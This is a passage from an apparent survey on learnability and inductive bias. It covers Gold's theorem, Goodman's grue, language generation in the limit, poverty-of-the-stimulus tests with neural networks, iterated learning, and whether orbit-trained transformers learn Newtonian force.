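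Johnson's main objection is that the argument uses "learnable" in two senses. In Gold's sense, which Johnson calls "identifiable", a class of languages is learnable if some learner, of any kind, eventually settles on the target from every possible presentation. When people say that children can learn natural languages, they mean "learnable" in a sense Johnson calls "acquirable", which is roughly that almost any normal child in normal surroundings will acquire the local language, or something close enough to it, between the ages of one and five.

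Neither property implies the other. Children must learn a language from a limited number of sentences, about 4,280,000 by one estimate that Johnson cites. Gold's learner has no such limit. If it did, it could not reliably distinguish even two languages with a single sentence in common, since the presenter could repeat that sentence until the limit was reached. On the other hand, Gold's learner must handle presentations that no child meets, such as one that repeats "aa" until the learner makes a particular guess.

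The argument for innate grammar therefore combines a theorem about identifiability with an observation about acquisition. Johnson compares this to worrying that calculators won't work because Kurt Gödel proved that no accurate calculator can compute every arithmetical truth. The objection shows that the argument fails as a proof, but it doesn't show that children lack innate knowledge of grammar, which we would need other evidence to determine.

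Probabilistic accounts of learning replace the presenter with a fixed source that produces sentences at random. Suppose a speaker of the infinite language would say "a" half the time, "aa" a quarter of the time, "aaa" an eighth of the time, and so on. The chance that twenty sentences from this speaker would all be "a" or "aaa" is (5/8)²⁰, or about 1 in 12,000. A learner who heard such a run would have good reason to abandon the infinite language, even though every sentence fits it. Missing sentences are now evidence, which they could not be when the presenter could delay any sentence for arbitrarily long.

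Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi took this idea much further in 2007. Their ideal learner considers every computable probability distribution over texts and gives more weight to those that a shorter program can produce. Suppose the text is written in binary and comes from a computable distribution μ. At each symbol t, let sₜ be the expected squared error in the probability that the learner assigns to the next symbol. An earlier theorem by Ray Solomonoff then gives

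Σ sₜ ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. The total error is finite even for an endless text, so the errors must shrink towards zero. Nothing in this learner is specific to language.

No computer could run this learner, though, and if K(μ) is a million bits, the bound allows a total error of about 350,000. The learner only has to predict text, whereas Gold's has to name a grammar. It also has a strong inductive bias, a preference for short programs.

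Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin, in their 2011 book *Linguistic Nativism and the Poverty of the Stimulus*, argue that Gold's model is too demanding because the learner must succeed even against a hostile presenter, and too lenient because the learner has unlimited time and computing power. They also distinguish the languages that a learner can entertain from those that it can reliably learn. Gold's theorem limits only the second group, so a child could entertain a very wide range of languages while reliably learning only some of them. Clark and Lappin see a more serious problem in explaining how a learner could do the computation in a reasonable time.

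These replies dispute how well the theorem describes language learning, but not the theorem itself. On these accounts, a learner still needs an inductive bias, but it can consist of general preferences and assumptions about the source of the sentences rather than a list of permitted grammars.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a more basic difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Given some future date, an object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. Each applies one predicate to every emerald, but they conflict about emeralds first examined after the date.

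Goodman introduced "bleen" to answer the objection that the definition of "grue" mentions a date. "Bleen" applies to things examined before the date and found blue, and to green things not examined before then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so to them "green" would be the word that depends on a date. "Glim" and "dorp" had the same effect in the blick example. We therefore can't choose between "green" and "grue" by checking their internal consistency or the form of their definitions.

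Goodman's own answer was that when two predicates conflict in this way, we should project the better entrenched one, meaning the one people have used more in past predictions. People have made many predictions using "green", or other words for the same things, and almost none using "grue". New scientific terms can inherit some entrenchment from related older terms.

The obvious objection is that entrenchment describes a habit without justifying it. A community that had always made its predictions with "grue" would have as good a record as ours, because "grue" and "green" have both been true of every emerald observed so far. By the standard of entrenchment, its members should expect later emeralds to be blue. Goodman could accept this, since he wanted to identify which inductions are valid by the standards of actual practice and didn't think anyone could guarantee their success. But then entrenchment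 can only settle disputes within a community. Two communities with different histories would each be right by their own standard and would still disagree about the next emerald.

In the 1990s, Oliver Schulte used the theory of learning in the limit to suggest another reason to prefer "green". Suppose emeralds either stay green forever or turn blue from some unknown day onward. A learner that predicts green until it sees a blue emerald will change its mind at most once. A learner that begins by predicting a switch may have to change its mind twice, if emeralds stay green until it stops predicting a switch and then turn blue. This advantage depends on the list of possibilities. Someone who thinks in terms of "grue" could draw up a parallel list, in which emeralds either stay grue forever or turn bleen on some day, and on that list the grue learner needs fewer changes of mind.

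The emerald case is easier than Gold's example in one respect, because an emerald examined after the date will refute one of the two rules, whereas no valid string can refute the bold learner. In both cases, which rule is correct depends on something outside the sample, namely the colour of the later emeralds or the language that the presenter chose.

### Generating valid sentences without identifying the language

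Gold's learner has to name the language, but a speaker mostly has to produce sentences in it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that this second task is far easier. They kept Gold's presenter and changed what counts as success. After each example, the learner must output a string that it hasn't yet seen, and it succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the target. They proved that one algorithm can do this for every list of candidate languages, even an infinite list, as long as each language is infinite. (A finite language would run out of new strings, so the theorem doesn't apply to the finite sets of a's.)

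Their example uses whole numbers in place of sentences. The target is a sequence with equal steps, which either starts somewhere and goes up forever or extends forever in both directions. No learner can identify every such target, for much the same reason as before. Each time the learner guesses a starting point, the presenter can extend the examples below it. But once the learner has seen 5 and 8, it can safely output 11, 14, 17 and so on, because any target that contains 5 and 8 must also contain these numbers. The learner doesn't need to know where the sequence starts or whether its steps are smaller than 3.

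Other collections have no safe strings like these. Suppose the target is an evenly spaced upward sequence plus some finite set of stray numbers. Everything the learner has seen so far might be stray, but it can still take the two largest numbers it has seen and output the next one at the same spacing. Because there are only finitely many stray numbers, the two largest will eventually both come from the regular sequence, and every output after that is valid.

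Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a language critical if it fits the examples so far and lies inside every earlier language on the list that also fits them. At step t, their general algorithm looks at the first t languages, takes the last critical one, and outputs an unseen string from it. If the algorithm instead worked through the list and kept each language until an example ruled it out, it would never move past a language that properly contains the target, as Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) also explain in *On the Limits of Language Generation*.

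To see why this works, suppose the target is number z on the list. Only finitely many languages come before it, so after some point the presenter has shown a sentence that rules out each one lacking some sentence of the target. The earlier languages that remain all contain the target, which makes the target critical from then on. By definition, any later critical language must lie inside the target. So once t has also reached z, the algorithm always chooses the target or a language inside it. It never determines which of the two it has chosen, but either gives valid strings.

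*Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) drops the earlier assumption that the candidates fit in a list and characterizes the families, of any size, for which generation is possible. It also shows that if any generator works for a family, then one that ignores the order and frequency of the examples also works.

The algorithm gives up breadth for safety, because it may retreat to smaller and smaller parts of the target. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an English generator that never makes a mistake but only produces sentences saying that it is good, each with one more "very" than the last. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) examines whether this sacrifice is necessary, and finds collections for which no algorithm can produce all the rest of the target if the examples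 stop at some finite point.

Covering a fixed share of the target is possible, however. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measure this by listing the target's strings in a fixed order, k₁, k₂, k₃ and so on. If O is the set of strings that the algorithm outputs, its lower density is

lim inf |O ∩ {k₁, …, k_N}| / N as N → ∞,

which is roughly the share of the list that the outputs never fall below in the long run. On some collections the 2024 algorithm has a density of zero. Kleinberg and Wei found one that always reaches at least 1/8.

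Later that year, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised the guarantee to 1/2. A deterministic algorithm can't do better even if it knows the target, because the presenter can keep showing the next unused string and reach about half of the strings before the algorithm does. If the presenter shows only a subset of the language with density α, the best guarantee is α/2. Cai and colleagues gave a simpler proof of the 1/2 result and showed that a randomized algorithm can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, against a presenter who fixes the order of the examples beforehand.

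A generator can cover a good share of a language overall and still leave large gaps. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) places the strings at points in a space and requires good coverage in every sufficiently large region. If the space is a line, for some collections no generator can guarantee positive coverage, but one generator is still the best possible for every target at once. In two or more dimensions, there may be no such generator. Doing as well as possible on one target can mean doing worse on another, so a designer has to decide which targets matter more. This resembles the choice between the cautious and bold learners, but here all the generators eventually produce only valid strings and differ in how much they cover.

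Valid output is also weak evidence that the generator has a stable concept of the language. Kleinberg and Wei studied algorithms that guess a language at each step and succeed if, from some point on, every guess is a subset of the target language. For some collections of languages, any such algorithm must keep returning to guesses that cover a vanishing share of the target. The best algorithms can also make guesses with density 1 in the target infinitely often, but they then have to switch between broad and narrow guesses forever.

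Sometimes a generator can produce valid output even though it can't name a suitable language. In an example from Kleinberg and Wei, each candidate language contains every natural number except one. Suppose the target leaves out an odd number and the presenter shows only even numbers. No other candidate fits inside the target, and the examples don't show which odd number is missing. But a generator that outputs larger and larger numbers will eventually pass the missing one, and everything it produces after that is valid.

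"Correct" therefore means different things for identification and generation, though both take the target as given. For a real language, the closest thing to a target is agreement among its speakers. Two learners that have both identified the target agree on which sentences are valid, but two successful generators may have no outputs in common. After seeing 5 and 8, one could continue with 11, 17 and 23 and the other with 14, 20 and 26. These outputs don't conflict, because neither generator has rejected the other's numbers.

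A generator can even follow the wrong rule and never make a mistake. Someone who always moved the first auxiliary, but only asked questions like the one about the newts, would produce only grammatical English. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove a version of their theorem in which the presenter supplies a prompt and the learner has to complete it. If the prompt is the statement about the zebras that don't dance, the two rules give different questions, and only one is grammatical.

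## Whether children need innate structure to reach the correct grammar

English-speaking children rarely hear questions like "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", yet they mostly follow move-main. In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, three- to five-year-olds made many errors on such questions but usually put the main clause's auxiliary at the front. For example, a child might say that auxiliary twice: "Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?" Linguists call Chomsky's case for an inborn hierarchical bias the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

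### The premises and their critics

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Several rules fit the sentences that a child hears, and the sentences that would rule out the wrong ones are missing or too rare.
2. Children settle on the correct rule anyway.
3. A learner with only general-purpose abilities could not reliably do this from the same sentences.
4. So children must have innate biases that are specific to language.

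Gold's theorem assumes that the learner eventually hears every sentence in the language. The poverty of the stimulus argument claims that children don't hear certain sentences, and researchers can check that claim by counting how often those sentences occur in the speech children hear.

Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, challenge the first premise. They list thirteen claims that writers conflate under the argument's name, such as that children learn quickly or that the speech they hear is full of errors. In the version they consider strongest, the sentences that would show a child which grammar is correct do exist, but they are so rare that a typical child never hears enough of them.

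The linguist Geoffrey Sampson objects to a stronger version of the argument, which says that the child has no evidence at all for the rule. He asks how the linguist knows that the rule holds. If she found evidence in people's speech, a child could have found it too. If she relies on innate knowledge of the rule, she has assumed what she set out to prove.

Pullum and Scholz examined four published examples and concluded that none held up. They objected that linguists hadn't done the empirical work, but they didn't claim that nativism, the view that some knowledge of language is innate, is false. *How poor is the stimulus?* (Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Pullum and Scholz found deciding examples for yes-or-no questions in the *Wall Street Journal*, in literature and arguably in speech to children.

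They also doubt that children learn exactly what linguists say they learn. Nobody tells a child that "Who did they think that was available?" is ungrammatical. If children start with a general rule about question words, it is hard to explain how they discover this exception. But a child who learns what can follow "that" one pattern at a time will never hear this pattern, and so has no reason to adopt it.

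Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, replied that the deciding evidence exists but is insufficient. They estimated that the relevant questions make up under 0.1% of the sentences in speech to children. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.22% for a mixture of speech and simple writing, using a filter designed to overcount. In ten million words, or about 1.4 million sentences, these rates would give at most about 1,400 and 3,000 examples respectively. A learner that already favours move-main needs only a few examples, but one that favours the alternative may need thousands. The first premise is therefore hard to judge without the third.

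*The learnability of abstract syntactic principles* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier, 2011) challenges the third premise. It considers an ideal Bayesian learner that can represent both linear and hierarchical grammars and has no language-specific bias towards either. The learner scores whole grammars, much as Ahuja and colleagues later did for their two small ones. Perfors and colleagues argue that, given typical speech to children, such a learner could recognize that the language has hierarchical phrase structure. Many kinds of sentence provide evidence for phrases, so the learner can favour a hierarchical grammar even if it never hears the questions that would decide between the two types.

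Perfors and colleagues accept the nativist point that the learner must be able to represent hierarchical grammars from the start. They also set out to explain how a learner could discover phrase structure in general, which supports the auxiliary rule but is not the rule itself. *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick, Pietroski, Chomsky and colleagues, 2011) describes a different goal, which is to find invariant properties of human languages that could be attributed to the learner. By that standard, a learner that could have acquired either kind of grammar doesn't explain why all human languages use phrases.

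In their 1996 book *Rethinking Innateness*, Jeffrey Elman and colleagues agreed that learners need innate constraints but thought it implausible that these take the form of grammatical rules. A brain could instead constrain learning through its architecture or the timing of its development. The earlier experiments with recurrent networks illustrate the idea. Squashing the numbers in an LSTM's hidden state made it less likely to move the first auxiliary, even though the squashing operation contains no rule about auxiliaries.

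### Networks trained on what children hear

Researchers can use networks to test the third premise, provided the networks learn from roughly what a child hears. Most of the question-formation results came from toy grammars, and commercial language models are trained on far more words than any child hears. Yedetore and colleagues instead used CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children. They removed the children's own words and trained LSTMs and transformers on about 8.5 million of the remaining words, with ten seeds for each architecture.

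The first test compared the probabilities each network assigned to six versions of a question. For the statement "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the correct version is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" This type ranked second to last in both architectures. The top-ranked type was "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which puts the first auxiliary at the front but deletes the main one. Over 70% of the time, the most probable version depended at least partly on word order.

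In a second experiment, the networks learned to turn statements into questions from 10,870 real examples. They almost always chose the right first word on new examples of the same kind. On statements that separate the two rules, they fitted move-first better than move-main, but they didn't follow it consistently. With some pairs of auxiliaries, they usually moved whichever came first. With other pairs, they usually chose the same word regardless of its position, and with still others, they began the question with an auxiliary that wasn't in the statement. So most of these networks learned habits tied to particular words rather than a consistent alternative grammar of questions.

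The result shows that a learner can predict child-directed speech well without generalizing as children do, but some other general-purpose learner might still succeed. Yedetore and colleagues think their result makes this less likely, because LSTMs and transformers are the best general-purpose learners of text available. But their networks learned only from words, while a child also has intonation, sight and some idea of what people mean.

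Yang and colleagues broadened the test to four phenomena in a benchmark called POSH-Bench. Each item pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and a network passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
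| Islands (phrases that a question word can't come out of) | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding (who "herself" can refer to) | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

They trained on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. Estimates of what a child has heard by age five mostly fall between 10 and 50 million. About three quarters of the text at those sizes was transcribed speech, and the rest was simple writing such as children's stories. From these smaller corpora they removed direct evidence, which was every sentence they could identify that would decide between the right and wrong rules for questions or binding. They then checked 1,000 suspicious sentences for each and found no remaining direct evidence for questions and six examples for binding.

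The table gives average accuracy in percent over three seeds. The 10- and 50-million-word networks had no direct evidence, and the 100-million-word networks had the full corpus. The last column is for a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four and cannot represent phrases.

| | Transformer, 10M | Transformer, 50M | Transformer, 100M | LSTM, 100M | 5-gram, 10M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
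| Question formation | 55.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 45.1 | 60.7 |
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 82.8 | 58.3 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 75.9 | 45.3 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 82.1 | 77.4 |

Transformers beat chance on all four phenomena after training on only 10 million words with the direct evidence removed, which is the main finding against nativism. Restoring that evidence made little difference. At 50 million words, accuracy went from 53.8% to 54.1% on questions and from 65.1% to 62.1% on binding. The networks must have learned whatever they did about these constructions mostly from other kinds of sentences, as Perfors and colleagues would expect.

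The 5-gram results weaken this considerably. At 10 million words, the 5-gram model, which has no phrases, did better than the transformer on questions and equally well on "wanna". Networks trained on Wikipedia, where "wanna" hardly ever occurs, did badly on those pairs, and Yang and colleagues suspect that they relied on associations between particular words. The results for islands show a similar pattern. The transformer scored 93.7% and the 5-gram model 76.8% on islands formed by clauses with "whether" and similar words. They scored 37.4% and 25.6% on islands inside complex noun phrases, where the transformer was still at 41.6% after 50 million words.

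Binding offers the best evidence of real learning, but a linear rule could explain much of that too. On the simpler pairs, like the one about the boy and the girl, the transformers' scores rose from 61.0% at 10 million words to 91.1% at 100 million, while the 5-gram model stayed near 40%. On harder pairs, such as "The queen said that the boy who helped the girl likes himself" and the same sentence with "herself", the transformers' scores rose only from 44.6% to 55.1%. A network that matched the reflexive to the nearest noun would score much like the transformers did at 100 million words, because it would get the simpler pairs right and two of the four sentence patterns used in the harder pairs. The recurrent networks followed the same kind of rule when they made verbs agree with the nearest noun.

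Children provide the main evidence on the other side. In the studies that Yang and colleagues collected, accuracy on questions rose from 38% among children under about four and a half to 80% by age six. Accuracy on binding rose from 57.5% at four to 89.4% at six, and on complex noun phrase islands from 55.3% to 92.5% within about a year. The children acted sentences out or produced them, so their percentages can't be compared directly with the transformers'. But the children improved with age, while the transformers' accuracy on questions fell slightly as they read more.

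Training on more text eventually helps. GPT-2, a 2019 transformer with the same design as the larger networks here, was trained on 40 gigabytes of text and scored 78.7% on questions. GPT-5.4, when asked which sentence was grammatical, scored over 90% on every type of pair. These results show that a learner can master the constructions without built-in grammar, but not that it can do so with only as much data as a child gets.

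### Adding biases to a network

Yang and colleagues also tried to give transformers a better starting point. The first of their three added biases came from 2,000 training steps on strings of matched brackets before the network saw any English. The second was a strong structural bias, which pushed the network's attention to follow the grammatical relations that a parser had marked in each sentence. The third imitated a young child's short memory. When the network decides how much attention to give an earlier word, the score for a word d places back falls by

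d · rᵗ, with r = 0.6,

where t counts the passes through the training text. A word ten places back loses 6 points when t is 1 and about 0.06 when t is 10, so the network can gradually look further back.

With 10 million words of training, the structural bias gave the best results on three broad tests of English grammar, and the short-memory bias gave the second best. On POSH-Bench the differences were small and inconsistent. The structural bias helped with questions and binding but not islands, while bracket training combined with short memory helped with islands. If children depend on biases like these, they may need several at once. But these are only three biases, each implemented in one way, so the mixed results don't show that a general-purpose bias must fail.

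In 2025, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths started with a Bayesian learner whose prior favours certain abstract patterns in strings, and drew many artificial languages from that prior. They trained a network to learn these languages from a few examples each, adjusting its starting weights after each language so that it would learn the next more quickly. The resulting network could learn new artificial languages from very little data, as the Bayesian learner could. Unlike the Bayesian learner, it could also train on millions of words of English spoken to children, and it did modestly better on them than an ordinary network.

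This makes the word "innate" harder to apply. The network's architecture was unchanged and it contained no rule of English, but its starting weights biased it toward patterns that researchers had chosen with language in mind. Elman and colleagues could call this bias a constraint on learning, Chomsky could call it innate linguistic knowledge, and no experiment on the network would show which description is correct.

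### Languages that people don't learn

A learner can be tested on whether it reaches the grammar that children reach, but Chomsky also considers what it fails to learn. In a 2023 essay, "The False Promise of ChatGPT", he and two co-authors claimed that language models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones. The usual examples of impossible rules depend on counting words. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (Wang and Ma, 2026) describes a 2003 brain-imaging study which found that Broca's area, which is important for speech, gradually disengaged when people worked with unreal grammars. If a network has no such limits, its success with English is weak evidence of how children learn the language.

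Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in 2024 by training small GPT-2 models on altered versions of a 100-million-word English corpus. They shuffled the words of each sentence in some versions, reversed them in others, and in others used a counting rule that put the marker of a verb's number four words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English most easily. Shuffling impaired learning the most, while the counting rule made only a small difference.

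Wang and Ma repeated the test with two alterations and added LSTMs to the models tested. One alteration reversed every sentence. The other put "NOT" at the start of sentences with an even number of words and at the end of the rest. They measured loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives the next word or piece of a word.

| GPT-2's final loss | Ordinary English | "NOT" by word count | Reversed |
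|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simple sentences | 0.83 | 1.63 | 1.81 |
| 100-million-word corpus | 2.81 | 2.73 | 3.54 |

On the simple sentences, a loss of 0.83 means that a model typically gave the right continuation a probability of about 44%, and a loss of 1.81 means about 16%. The LSTMs did about equally well on all three languages. Each condition had only one training run, so a difference as small as 2.81 versus 2.73 could easily come from the random seed.

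These results count against the claim that networks learn everything equally well. In principle, reversing a sentence neither adds nor removes information, so the transformer's trouble with reversed sentences must come from its own biases. But reversed English still has phrases, because reversing the right-hand side of every rule in a phrase-structure grammar gives a grammar for the mirror-image language, with the same tree for each sentence. The counting rule is therefore a better example of a rule that people supposedly can't learn as grammar, and it made almost no difference on the larger corpus.

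A 2025 study by Imry Ziv and colleagues tested more languages and more alterations, and found that GPT-2 usually learned the altered version of a language as easily as the original. Transformers evidently have inductive biases, but nobody has shown that these biases separate the languages people can learn from those they can't.

### Correctness as agreement among learners

Children reach the "correct" grammar when they agree with the people around them, who also learned the language as children. If earlier generations had the same biases, they will have shaped the language into one that a new child is likely to guess, which makes children's success easier to explain.

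Griffiths and Michael Kalish worked this out mathematically in 2007 for iterated learning, in which the first person in a chain speaks to the second, who infers a grammar and speaks to the third, and so on. They assumed that every learner has the same prior over grammars, updates it by Bayes' rule, and then adopts a grammar at random according to the updated probabilities. If some data could lead a learner from any grammar to any other, the chance of finding a given grammar far along the chain approaches that grammar's prior probability, whatever the first person spoke.

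Take learners who give move-main a prior probability of 80% and move-first 20%. Each hears one deciding question from the previous speaker, and speakers follow their own rule 90% of the time. A learner who hears a move-first question gives move-main a probability of

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31,

and one who hears a move-main question gives it about 0.97. If the previous speaker used move-first, the learner therefore adopts move-main with probability 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 0.97, or about 37%. Repeating the calculation gives the first row of the next table. In the second row the biases are swapped, and the chain starts with someone who uses move-main.

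| Chance that a speaker uses move-main | Start | 1st learner | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners lean 80% to move-main | 0% | 37% | 57% | 68% | 77% | 80% |
| Learners lean 80% to move-first | 100% | 63% | 43% | 32% | 23% | 20% |

The first speaker's grammar has no lasting effect on either chain. To see why the distribution of grammars stops changing once it reaches the prior, suppose that a speaker's grammar is a random draw from the prior. The learner hears some of the speaker's sentences and draws a grammar at random, weighting each grammar by its probability given those sentences. Averaged over everything the speaker might have said, the learner's grammar is also a random draw from the prior.

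Giving each learner more evidence slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends. The first chain would take about 17 generations to get halfway to 80% if each learner heard five deciding questions, compared with about one generation if each heard only one.

The result depends on learners choosing a grammar at random. If they instead always adopt the more probable grammar, a learner with the 80% prior who hears one question adopts whichever rule produced it, and in the long run the two grammars are equally common. If the prior for move-main were 95%, a single move-first question would never outweigh it, and every learner would use move-main. A chain of learners can therefore erase a bias or turn a strong preference into a universal rule, so the languages we observe are an imperfect guide to what learners prefer. Real children also learn from many people at once.

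Iterated learning doesn't settle whether the shared bias is specific to language, because a general preference for economical grammars would shape a language over generations just as an innate rule would. But iterated learning does change how to read the second premise. Children may guess right about questions they have hardly ever heard because earlier children, with no more evidence, made the same guess.

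A learner with other biases lacks this advantage. In a community that uses move-main, a learner who leans 80% toward move-first adopts the community's rule 63% of the time after one question that distinguishes the two rules, and about 97% of the time after five. Enough evidence can make up for a difference in bias, which may be why GPT-2 does so much better on questions than networks trained on about as much text as a child encounters. The remaining disagreements will be about constructions that rarely come up.

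On those constructions, the odd learner may apply one rule without exception and still be wrong, but only because the other speakers do something else. In a community of learners like itself, the same rule would be correct and a human child would be making mistakes. Goodman's two communities were in a similar position with "green" and "grue", except that they could eventually test their predictions by looking at an emerald.

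## Different physical theories learned from the same motion

A wrong theory of planetary motion should eventually put a planet in the wrong place, so in physics, unlike grammar, learners can settle a disagreement by observation. But two theories can agree about every familiar motion. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. These rules predict a planet's position without mentioning any cause. Isaac Newton later derived the same orbits from a force,

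F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If a planet feels only the sun's pull, the two theories give exactly the same orbit. A record of such orbits is therefore an ambiguous training set, and a network that learns to continue them could have learned either theory or neither.

### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

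Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. The network read the planets' positions at regular intervals and predicted the next ones. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse. When the network predicted positions 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stayed where they were.

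Vafa and colleagues used what they call an inductive bias probe to test whether the network had learned Newton's theory. Unlike a linear probe, it trains the network on small new tasks and tests how the network generalizes. Suppose we want to know whether a network groups objects by shape. We could invent many tasks in which the label depends only on shape, fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on a few examples of each, and show every copy new objects. If the network groups by shape, each copy should give a red triangle and a blue triangle the same label, whatever its task was.

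For the orbits, the procedure was as follows:

1. List the quantities that determine the motion according to the theory, which together make up the state. In Newton's theory these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples, and in each one the answer was a different weighted sum of the numbers in the state.
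3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, and have all the copies answer for the same new orbits.
4. For each pair of new orbits, measure how much the answers differ on average across the copies.
5. Repeat the process with a simple learner that receives the state directly, called the oracle, and compare the two sets of differences.

The network's copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state. If the network had generalized based on the Newtonian state, its copies should have given similar answers for the same pairs of orbits as the oracle did.

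Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet. After training on the true force at 1% of the points, it predicted the forces in our solar system poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five random samples of the network's answers.

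| Sample | Formula for the network's forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) · 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law. The planets' masses in the simulation never exceed 0.001, so the second formula gives about 0.54 for every planet and is hardly a law. When the researchers repeated the search with an oracle given the true state, they recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

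Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one test set, so the network need not have switched between laws. Perhaps no short formula describes its forces, and the search returned a different poor fit each time. Under either explanation, the network has no single theory of force. Its forces differ from Newton's for nearly every planet, but it has no rival concept of force that is incompatible with his.

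The same probe gave a more interesting result for the board game Othello, where the state is the board position. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, and the networks' top predictions were almost always legal. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. It was worse at telling boards apart when they allowed the same next moves (0.46) than when they allowed different ones (0.63). The other networks showed the same pattern. All the networks seem to lean towards a coarser concept than the board position, the set of legal moves, which different boards can share.

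One problem with the inductive bias probe is that fine-tuning changes the network under test. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and fitted a linear probe to the network before any fine-tuning. On 50 test sets of unfamiliar solar systems, the probe's estimates of the force correlated at 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. After full fine-tuning, the correlation between the network's own forces and the true ones was 0.05. The fine-tuning data contained only stars of mass 1, whereas the original training data covered a range of masses. This fine-tuning weakened the traces of speed and distance in the network's activity but left those of mass intact.

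Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had. In a simulation of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues found networks that predicted badly and contained almost no linearly readable information about energy. Fine-tuning one of them raised the correlation with the true energy from 0.21 to 0.71.

This reply shows that inaccurate force predictions after fine-tuning don't prove that the original network lacked information about force, but it doesn't show that the network had learned Newton's theory. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for about 83% of the variation in the force, and the probe's estimates were off by 24.5% on average. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from the probe contained 1/r², but also another term that depended on distance and the star's mass. The network may encode the force roughly without using it on a new task.

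### Two past positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had presented the positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and the network treated every bin as a separate symbol with its own random starting representation, so neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones until training brought them together. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to recover position from the trained network's representations of the bins. The probe's R² was only about 0.86, where 1 means exact recovery and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. In this representation, a circular orbit turns into four fuzzy clouds, which makes it hard to compute the distances that the force depends on.

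Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. When such a network predicts many steps ahead, it builds on its own earlier predictions, and small errors accumulate until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. This may be why Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better. To make the networks more robust, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training. With a suitable amount of noise, these networks beat the best ones with bins at every size of training set.

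They then varied the context length, the number of past positions the network can see. Their data consisted of ellipses of many sizes and shapes, with 100 positions each. They probed the trained networks for the force and for quantities that describe the whole ellipse, such as half its length and half its width. The table gives R² for the layer where each probe worked best.

| Context length | Force | Ellipse |
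|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Between these extremes, the force gradually became harder to read from the network as the context grew, and the ellipse became easier to read. Liu and colleagues call networks that represent the force Newtonian and those that represent the ellipse Keplerian.

It makes sense that a short context favours the force. Write q(t) for the planet's position at time t, Δt for the time between observations, and a(t) for its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. For small steps,

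q(t + Δt) ≈ 2q(t) − q(t − Δt) + (Δt)² · a(t).

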